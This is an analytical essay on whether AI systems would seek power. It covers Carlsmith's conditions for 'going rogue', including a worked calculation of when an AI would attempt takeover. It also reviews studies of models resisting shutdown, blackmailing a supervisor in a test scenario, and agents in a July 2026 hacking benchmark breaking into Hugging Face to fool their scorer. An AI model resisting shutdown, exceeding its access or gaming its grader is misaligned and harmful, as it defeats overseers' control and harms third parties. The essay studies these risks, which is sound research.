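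Scientist AI also faces a more practical difficulty, because people can easily turn a dialogue system into an agent, as Bengio himself remarked. Someone could ask Scientist AI which action was most likely to make money, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The predictor would then be part of a system with goals, even though it still had none itself. Bengio had acknowledged in 2023 that knowing how to build safe AI wouldn't ensure that everyone built it that way.

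Hinton has put more hope in machines that care about people. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he suggests that people might be able to keep AI systems "caring much more about people than they care about themselves". In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who can't bear to hear it cry and cares about its welfare.

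He turned this example into a proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that intelligent agents would soon form the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, and that developers should therefore give them something like maternal instincts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, another speaker at the conference, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

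Hinton's proposal brings back much of the wrong-values account. If every capable agent will want control, people's safety depends on what the agent cares about, whereas Carlsmith had hoped that engineers could keep people safe without getting an agent's values entirely right. Hinton also concedes a great deal by comparing the AI to a mother, because a baby can influence its mother but can't overrule her. Developers would still have to tell real care from an imitation.

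## Whether a reason to seek power is reason enough for takeover

Hinton's argument goes from an AI that finds control useful to an AI that takes it from people. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments of this kind tend to run together, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
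- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence includes two claims. The first is that some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals (Goal Realization). The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit). Several later writers, including Bales and colleagues, include only the first claim in their definitions. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either, which is that agents would pursue those things to a degree that is catastrophic for humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

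Thorstad's example of robbing a bank shows why each step needs its own argument. Money is useful to him and he works for a salary, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank to get more, and his scruples stop him. Even a bank robber may not want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling it unappealing whatever their chances.

The example shows that the inference is invalid, but not that an AI would have similar scruples. People who defend the argument usually say an AI would lack them because it would be misaligned.

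### How misaligned an AI would have to be

Thorstad replies that ordinary misalignment isn't enough to lead an AI to take over, and describes two kinds that might be. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", an AI may give that harm great weight, but it could gain enough of something else it values to outweigh it. Suppose an AI counts the loss of human control as −1,000,000 and each paperclip as 1. It wouldn't take over to gain a few thousand paperclips, but it would to gain two million.

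The usual evidence that training goes wrong comes from much smaller errors. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and kept chopping as fast as it could where this destroyed the forest. Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen and that some will go unnoticed, partly because an agent with bad goals has reason to hide them. But he points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the scale the argument needs. He expects a model trained on text about nearly everything people know to make fewer such errors.

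*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers some support for Thorstad's reply. Current models have to learn what people mean by honesty and harmlessness very early in training, so their motives may turn out less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The essay also acknowledges that a model could understand honesty and harmlessness without caring about either. A con artist, for example, understands honesty without valuing it, so this possibility is a weakness in Thorstad's reply.

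### Carlsmith's conditions

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith conceded that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He now thinks it isn't enough to show that part of an AI's motivation gives it some reason to seek power, and that one has to look at everything it wants and could do. He calls seeking power in problematic and unintended ways "going rogue" and sets out three groups of conditions for it.

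The agency conditions start from the planning and strategic awareness in his 2021 report. The AI's plans also have to drive its behavior, and it has to stick to them long enough to carry them out. People who plan to go to the gym every day often fail to stick to that plan. The AI also has to consider going rogue at all.

An AI that has never considered going rogue might reject the idea if it came up, as an honest employee would reject embezzling. Or it might act on the idea, like a man without a conscience who would rob his elderly neighbour if he thought of it. Carlsmith finds the second case much more worrying. It would be dangerous to depend on a superintelligent AI continuing to overlook an option it would take.

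The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about bringing about some outcome in the world, and that it cares about what happens over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code may not meet the second condition.

Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies want AI that can run a business or carry out a week-long project. He is less sure about the time horizon, because many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that plans over unlimited time. But such an AI could appear by accident, for example if an AI trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

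Finally, the incentives have to favour going rogue. Carlsmith compares the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative, using four factors:

- Satisfaction: how good the AI finds its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- Ambition: how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

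His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. In Thorstad's case the robber is sure to get away with it, so fear of failure plays no part and any restraint has to come mostly from inhibition.

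### A worked example

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on the four factors, but simple ones show how they interact. Suppose that staying loyal is worth 60 to an AI and the power it would gain from a takeover is worth 100. Its dislike of the necessary steps takes 10 off the value of success, and a failed attempt is worth −100. If *p* is its chance of success, the AI does better by attempting a takeover when

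*p* × (100 − 10) + (1 − *p*) × (−100) > 60

This simplifies to 190*p* > 160, so the AI needs a chance of success above about 84%. If it had no inhibition and failure were worth 0, the condition would be 100*p* > 60, so a chance above 60% would be enough.

In general, if *S* is the value of staying loyal, *A* the value of the power, *I* the inhibition and *F* the value of failure, the AI needs

*p* > (*S* − *F*) / (*A* − *I* − *F*)

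This is Shulman's 2010 comparison between cooperating and attacking, with a separate term for inhibition. The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change.

| Case | Loyalty | Power | Inhibition | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 10 | −100 | 84% |
| No inhibition | 60 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 80% |
| Failure costs nothing | 60 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 67% |
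| Neither restraint | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Loyalty is more attractive | 85 | 100 | 10 | −100 | 97% |
| Failure is far worse | 60 | 100 | 10 | −1,000 | 97% |
| Strong inhibition | 60 | 100 | 50 | −100 | No chance is high enough |

However bad failure would be, the AI will still attack if it is sure enough of winning, so people who rely on the threat of punishment are safe only while the AI thinks it could lose. Inhibition can restrain the AI even when it is certain to win. With an inhibition of 50, a certain takeover is worth only 50, which is less than staying loyal.

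Carlsmith distinguishes shaping what an AI wants ("motivation control") from shaping what it can do ("option control"). People use both to prevent crime, teaching children that it is wrong and making it hard to get away with. He thinks writers on AI risk have concentrated too much on the extremes, where either the AI's motives are perfect or it can do no harm whatever its motives. Developers could also make loyalty more rewarding for the AI. They could make a failed takeover attempt worse for it too, but he urges great caution about this for both ethical and practical reasons.

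Assigning numbers to an AI's motives makes them look tidier than they probably are. Carlsmith assumes only that the AI gives more weight to outcomes it thinks are more likely, not that it strictly calculates expected values or has consistent preferences. Some motives also don't fit neatly into one category. A person might refuse a deal because taking it would be greedy, even though neither the money nor the steps involved would bother them on their own.

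### When success is nearly certain

Carlsmith uses the four factors to explain why earlier writers found takeover so plausible. They often imagined an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which he takes to mean roughly that it could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure, and its inhibitions matter less because it can probably find a way to take over that doesn't involve anything it dislikes.

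Suppose the AI in the example has a 99% chance of success and has found a way to take over that it doesn't mind using. If staying loyal is worth 60, it does better by attempting a takeover when the power is worth more than about 62. Almost any preference for the power over staying loyal is now enough, so even a weak form of instrumental convergence supports the conclusion.

The AI would still have to prefer the outcome of a successful takeover. If it wanted people to stay in charge, it might value that outcome at 20, and making takeover easier would not make it more attractive. Thorstad's doubt about whether AI systems would want to dominate the world is therefore most important in the case that looks worst for his argument.

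People also disagree about whether inhibitions would restrain a very capable AI. An AI trained not to lie might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith thinks this problem may be manageable if developers have good control over an AI's inhibitions. They could add inhibitions against manipulating people, hacking and taking over, which would leave the AI far fewer routes to takeover.

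He finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not obvious that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and some might be guarding it. Rival projects would have powerful systems too.

But people would then depend on those other systems as well. Carlsmith calls it "global vulnerability" when people keep control only because AI systems choose not to seek power, or because people manage to restrict what those systems can do. He thinks this will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI. Several systems might work together against people, or they might go rogue separately. For example, one company's AI might break loose, and a second company's AI, brought in to stop it, might then break loose for its own reasons.

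More has to go wrong for several systems to take over than for one. All of them have to be misaligned, and if they work together, each has to prefer a deal with the others to a deal with people. If taking over is worth 100 to an AI and staying loyal is worth 60, two AIs with different goals that split the gains might get only 50 each, and would do better to stay loyal. But copies of one model might share the same goals and have no need to divide anything.

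### Tarsney on what power predicts

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about near-total power with a more mathematical argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He compares positions by the outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, that an agent could bring about from each. One position gives more power than another if it offers everything the other does and something more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to pick the more powerful position. Survival usually counts as more power because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcomes as a dead one.

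In a stricter case, the more powerful position expands the agent's choices in every direction, as money or computing power might. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility will then prefer that position and accept at least a small risk to get it.

The theory predicts less about choices that involve trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. One option lets it rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

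| What the agent wants | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

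The problem mostly disappears close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power will tempt most such agents, unless they expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. If future AI systems face many powerful rivals, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what they will do.

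Tarsney's exceptions correspond closely to Carlsmith's factors. An AI that does well without power has what Carlsmith calls satisfaction, and the drawbacks of seeking power that Tarsney considers include Carlsmith's inhibition and the consequences of failure. Both think that an AI's particular goals matter least when it could have almost total power. But Tarsney's result is mainly about how attractive such power is, and an AI also has to consider how likely it is to get that power. He leaves open how likely an AI would be to seek power when its chances were low and failure would leave it worse off, and calls this the most interesting thing to calculate.

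Tarsney also points out that one agent can have power without taking it from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes something to fight over when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. That may well be true of people and AI systems, but the claim that AI would disempower humanity requires it as a further premise.

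### Amodei's criticism and the replies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. He wrote that this view mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He also thought that it assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers had found real models to be psychologically much more complex.

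Amodei thinks some AI behaviour will be coherent and persistent, that some of this behaviour will be destructive, and that there is reason to worry even without a detailed story about the cause. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways, so they might all fail together. Carlsmith has a similar concern about vulnerability to several systems at once.

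The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that writers described an AI that wanted only paperclips because it was easier to explain, and that an AI that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would behave the same way. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict.

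Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but Amodei's objection is better read as a point about their content. Thorstad has many goals too, and he doesn't rob the bank because some of them count against it. An AI that wants staples as well as paperclips has one more use for power. If it also strongly dislikes deceiving people, its inhibition in the worked example might rise from 10 to 50, and it would no longer attempt a takeover, however likely it was to succeed.

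Mowshowitz also argues that an AI could pose this danger without judging actions only by their consequences. He thinks an AI guided by virtues would conclude that becoming more powerful was good, and that one guided by rules would seek power as far as the rules allowed. His claim about virtues is doubtful, since many people consider a hunger for power a vice. He concedes a lot by accepting that the second AI would stay within its rules, because an AI that never broke effective rules against force and deception would have few ways to take over.

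Finally, Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act optimally, as he thinks people do when they become very skilled in some area. But chess players don't usually stop caring about other things as they improve. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, greater intelligence alone shouldn't remove an AI's scruples. Carlsmith suggests, more narrowly, that an AI might keep the inhibitions it endorsed and discard the rest, as a person might try to get rid of an irrational phobia.

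Another defence of Amodei doesn't assume that the AI has scruples. A coding agent might understand that seizing more computers would make its program more likely to be finished, and still just write the program. Training may have given it a good programmer's habits without giving it the goal of maximising the chance that the program exists. It then wouldn't meet Carlsmith's conditions for agency, because planning for that outcome wouldn't drive its behaviour. This defence seems more plausible for familiar work than for projects nobody has attempted, where an agent has to work out what would succeed.

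The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who thought Amodei had reversed the burden of proof, because developers should have to show that their projects won't destroy the world. Thorstad thinks the political attention given to the risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Precautions therefore shouldn't require definitive proof. But an argument that falls short of proof might support a probability of 50% or of 0.1%, and the replies to Amodei do little to establish which.

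### Evidence that would settle each step

Researchers could test whether power is useful by giving AI agents ordinary tasks with and without extra money, computers or permissions. They would measure how often the extras helped and at what point adding more stopped helping. If most tasks benefited only from a small amount, power would still be useful for many goals, but an AI would have little reason to seek it on a large scale.

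Researchers who want to learn whether agents would pursue power have to let them take something useful that nobody assigned to them, and vary Carlsmith's factors one at a time. Suppose an agent takes forbidden computer access in 2% of runs when it expects to get caught and 40% when it doesn't. The risk of failure is probably restraining it, and that restraint would weaken as the agent became more capable. If the rate stayed at 2% in both conditions, the agent would seem to have either an inhibition against taking forbidden access or no interest in the access. Researchers could tell these apart by offering the same access with permission. The results would mean much less if the agent could tell it was being tested.

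Nobody can safely give an AI the chance to disempower humanity just to see whether it would, so the evidence for that step has to be indirect. It would help to know whether an agent still holds back when the potential gain is larger or when it finds a route that its rules don't quite forbid, and whether models from different companies fail in the same situations. An agent that turned down small gains but took large ones whenever it thought it could do so safely would be strong evidence against Thorstad's view. Consistent restraint would support his view, but only for gains as large as researchers had been able to make the agent believe were available.

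## Whether trained systems seek power as a means to other goals

Researchers can now give a trained system a computer and a long task and watch what it does, instead of asking it whether it wants power. Its behavior supports the instrumental argument if it gains or keeps some power (staying switched on counts) because that helps it reach another goal, and if nobody told it or directly trained it to do so. Otherwise, it may be following instructions, repeating a trained habit or pursuing power for its own sake.

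### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research published a test that closely resembles the coffee robot example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen leading models worked through maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

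Thorstad isn't surprised by this, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown was more than an interruption. How often they resisted depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown came before the current task reduced its rate only to 67%, while telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2%.

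In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test of the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times and used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
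| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after Gemini has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance to shutdown, because handing in its answers early or saving its work also counted as failing to comply. In some runs, though, it tried to disable the shutdown script despite the advance instruction. With the clearest wording, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, each complied in all 500 runs. Zero failures in those 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

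Google DeepMind concluded that the models were confused about priorities. The user had asked them to finish the maths but also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Gemini's written reasoning before it resisted was about completing the maths or saving its progress. The team saw little evidence that models value survival for its own sake. The models' response to the threat of replacement supports this, because the threat should have provoked a survival instinct if they had one.

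Gemini behaved much like Russell's coffee robot, resisting shutdown while its task was unfinished and complying afterwards. Omohundro and Russell never claimed that machines would have a survival instinct, so this behavior is consistent with their argument. Confused priorities and instrumental reasoning are therefore compatible explanations. When it is unclear which instruction comes first, a model may put the task first because it can't finish if it is off.

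Readers of DeepMind's post argued about this in the comments. One thought the models probably did see that avoiding shutdown was useful but gave more weight to explicit instructions, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful thing a model might find useful. A second commenter distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model sees that shutdown would interrupt its present task, from a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve itself. The test was consistent with the narrow kind alone. The first commenter replied that both involved the same reasoning, and that a model would only have to think harder to see that it applied to more tasks.

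The coffee example describes only the narrow kind of power-seeking. Whether it grows depends on the task as well as on how hard the model thinks, since money or a second computer wouldn't help a model finish its last few maths problems. The models may also have been doing what they were asked, because the instruction to finish the maths was in a sense an instruction to stay on.

Some of the resistance may have been a kind of role-play. Among the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle in a third of those without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one. In about 2% of all runs with the instruction, Gemini failed to comply and didn't mention this possibility. Imitation of fiction explains the results less well, because every model complied in the version most like a film, which threatened to wipe and replace the model.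 Training that rewards finishing the task explains them best, though neither team tested this directly.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future models probably will too, but he denies this shows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He points out that the models were doing harmless maths, that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one of the thirteen models. The last point is less reassuring than it seems, because the three most capable models resisted most when those instructions were absent. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but when the more capable models in a test resist more, the results are a poor guide to how their successors will behave.

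### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment placed models in scenarios where they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and a company's. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to a company's fictional emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

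*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of an announcement in which Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed "at least some willingness" to do things such as blackmail people or spy for a competitor, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. It said it knew of no such case in real use.

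The experiment is closer to the instrumental argument than the maths test is, because nobody asked the model to blackmail anyone and a hold over the supervisor is a form of power. The purpose of that power is less clear. The model may have acted to stay in operation and pursue its assigned goal, or it may simply have continued the story. The emails supply a deadline, a secret and a man with a great deal to lose, and blackmail is a predictable next step in a thriller with those elements. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle this, because a model playing a schemer would also write down reasons for scheming.

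Training that rewards finishing a task by any means explains the blackmail less well than it explains the maths test, since threatening a supervisor isn't a step in ordinary office work. For the blackmail, imitation of fiction is a stronger rival to the instrumental explanation. Researchers could compare the two by keeping the affair in the emails but telling the model that its replacement would carry on its work equally well. If the threats mostly stopped, the instrumental explanation would be more plausible.

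Even if the behaviour is imitation, a model with access to real emails could send a real threat. But researchers designed the scenarios to put models under pressure, so the "some willingness" found in them does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

### The break-in of July 2026

The most informative case so far happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software. In each task, from a set called ExploitGym, an agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models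 and datasets, and got into its servers and some of its private data.

No person had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers. She and the other investigators from METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents had worked out the answers to all the tasks within hours. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. Many of them couldn't use it, because some ExploitGym tasks can't be solved in the intended way.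 So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test actually had no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have more than one reason.

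| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
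| To help other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. It had used GPT-5.6 Sol to make them, but about 5% of the attackers ran on that same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Nearly all the other attackers ran on an unreleased research model.

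### Power, reward or persistence

People have described the incident as power-seeking, reward-seeking and over-persistence. These descriptions are compatible, because reward-seeking refers to the agents' goal, power-seeking to their means of pursuing it, and over-persistence to how far they would go.

The agents gained power by getting into other people's computers, obtaining wider access to the internet, and eventually acquiring administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own systems. Most of this was a means to an end. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs in its test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest.

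The agents apparently wanted a passing score, or something close to it. OpenAI was testing them, not training them, so a pass would have brought them nothing. Turner had allowed that some networks might learn to pursue reward, and these agents look like an example. But some of them gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Many who did so thought they had already spoiled their chances, and one concluded "Sacrifice rational." Others helped without any benefit to their own task, which a simple wish for a high personal score doesn't explain.

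A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that score-seeking is inferred from behaviour, and that the incident doesn't show a goal that would persist in other settings. The forum post *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* offers a related reading, in which the agents were certain that only success would count with their grader, even on a clearly impossible task.

The evidence for over-persistence comes mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the attack the longer OpenAI let them work. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task's scope, but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We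 should continue."

OpenAI also found that training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. During part of the training of the model behind most of the attack, attempts to access things outside the task became more common, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

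This makes it hard to say that nobody trained the agents to seek power. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded break-ins when it rewarded results that agents had obtained that way. Ngo and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that training might reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself, and some of the agents' interest in credentials could be a habit of that kind. But the agents had to work out that Hugging Face might hold clues about a scorer, and they wrote down their reasoning. Most likely, training taught them to look for access whenever they got stuck, and they decided where to look by planning.

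Role-play is a weaker explanation here than in the blackmail study. The agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company and that they had no permission to attack it. When one suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). That objection would be odd if the agents believed that everything was a game. Still, OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise, which may have made hacking seem normal. Imitation may also explain some of their language, such as asking one another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games.

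The agents had inhibitions, in Carlsmith's sense, but these inhibitions rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them tried to do so.

### Why the label matters

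The remedy depends on which description is right. If the agents were mainly too persistent, developers can remove impossible tasks and reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck. If they mainly wanted a high score, fixing the tasks won't be enough, because an agent can also raise its score on a possible task by fooling the scorer, and if the scorer is a person, the agent has a reason to deceive people. METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, perhaps because the agents thought only the automated scorer mattered. If training has given agents a general habit of acquiring access, the danger extends to any long task in which they meet an obstacle.

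A comment on Redwood Research's blog lists some cases from more ordinary work. It says that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes how Sol, trying to keep a data pipeline running, searched for hidden credentials and moved them between machines without permission. In another case that OpenAI reported, an agent told to post its results only to a company chat spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted publicly. OpenAI called the behaviour in the system card rare, and cautioned that what it sees internally may not carry over to customers' use.

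The data pipeline is a better example of the instrumental argument than the hacking test, because the job did not call for a search for credentials. But the power gained was small and useful only for that job. The public post is harder to classify, since it broke a rule without giving the agent any lasting control.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI's customers use. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on context, as it did in the shutdown tests. But companies run agents in very large numbers. If 3% of runs led to a break-in without those instructions and software, a hundredfold drop would still leave 300 break-ins per million runs.

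### How much of the older argument this supports

The evidence bears most directly on the step Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, which moves from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. Critics of Omohundro had objected that a chess program never considers anything beyond the board, but the agents of July 2026 looked well beyond their test and took what they found because they thought it would help. Carlsmith allowed in 2021 that training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, but at least some training has produced systems that do.

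The seemingly contradictory results on self-preservation also fit the instrumental argument. Gemini tried to avoid shutdown while it had work to finish, but some of the agents in July deliberately risked ending their own runs. In both cases, the goal seems to have mattered more than the system's own survival. Bostrom said in 2012 that survival might matter little to software whose copies could carry on.

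The central claim of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different goals will tend to acquire the same things, and none of this work tests it well. The agents in July had hundreds of different tasks, but nearly all of them were trying to pass the same kind of test. To check the claim, researchers would have to give similar agents unrelated goals and see whether they acquired the same things. The results also don't bear on Turner's theorems, which aren't about trained systems.

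The evidence doesn't cover long-term goals either. The agents worked for days, and some left notes so that newer agents could take over their projects, but those projects had no purpose beyond the test. An agent with a short-term goal may cheat to achieve it, but has little reason to seek wider power. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and Carlsmith's 2025 conditions both involve a longer time horizon.

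Cotra thinks less is missing than this suggests. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring newer, more capable models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring, until they controlled how the company built its next systems.

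Cotra's forecast about ability is plausible, given what the agents managed in a few days without OpenAI noticing. Her fraction is harder to defend, because the missing part includes a goal that outlasts the task and a settled intention to deceive people, and nobody knows how far present training is from producing either. The commenter on Redwood Research's blog says the path from score-seeking to takeover is a coherent threat model, but that the incident doesn't establish it. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. On the second point, the public has only OpenAI's own account.

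## Power-seeking in company and government policy documents, 2024–2026

AI companies and governments have written rules for the kind of system Omohundro described, but most of the rules don't address his question of what goals such a system would have. Some set a test of whether a model *could* get around the people supervising it. Others list loss of control as a risk without specifying its causes. A few name power-seeking itself, either as a tendency to look for or as something a model must not do.

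The earliest company frameworks mainly addressed what AI models were able to do. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before a 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to write them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the three companies' policies. The dangers it lists are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication. ARC had tested GPT-4 for the last of these.

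### Google DeepMind's levels of instrumental reasoning

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* introduced Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without precautions. It dealt mostly with people misusing models. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) added what it called deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system would deliberately undermine human control. To catch this early, it proposed to watch for "instrumental reasoning".

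Google DeepMind asks whether a model is good enough at instrumental reasoning to be dangerous if it tried, which turns Omohundro's claim about what a capable system would do into something testable.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, describes two levels of capability. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring what the model writes, including its notes to itself. The framework suggests using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning at the first level, but proposes only research for the second.

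Google DeepMind called its framework's section on misalignment "illustrative only" and set no conditions that a model at either level of instrumental reasoning had to meet before release. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company was preparing for models that might stop people from turning them off. The section doesn't mention shutdown, so the article had in effect turned "instrumental reasoning" back into the more familiar example of Russell's coffee robot.

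In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dropped the word "exploratory" and attached duties to the first level. It also reclassified that level as a Tracked Capability Level, a new category for risks of significant but not severe harm, and removed the second level. The framework now links severe misalignment risk to a model's ability to do AI research, for example when it can replace any of Google's teams working to improve AI.

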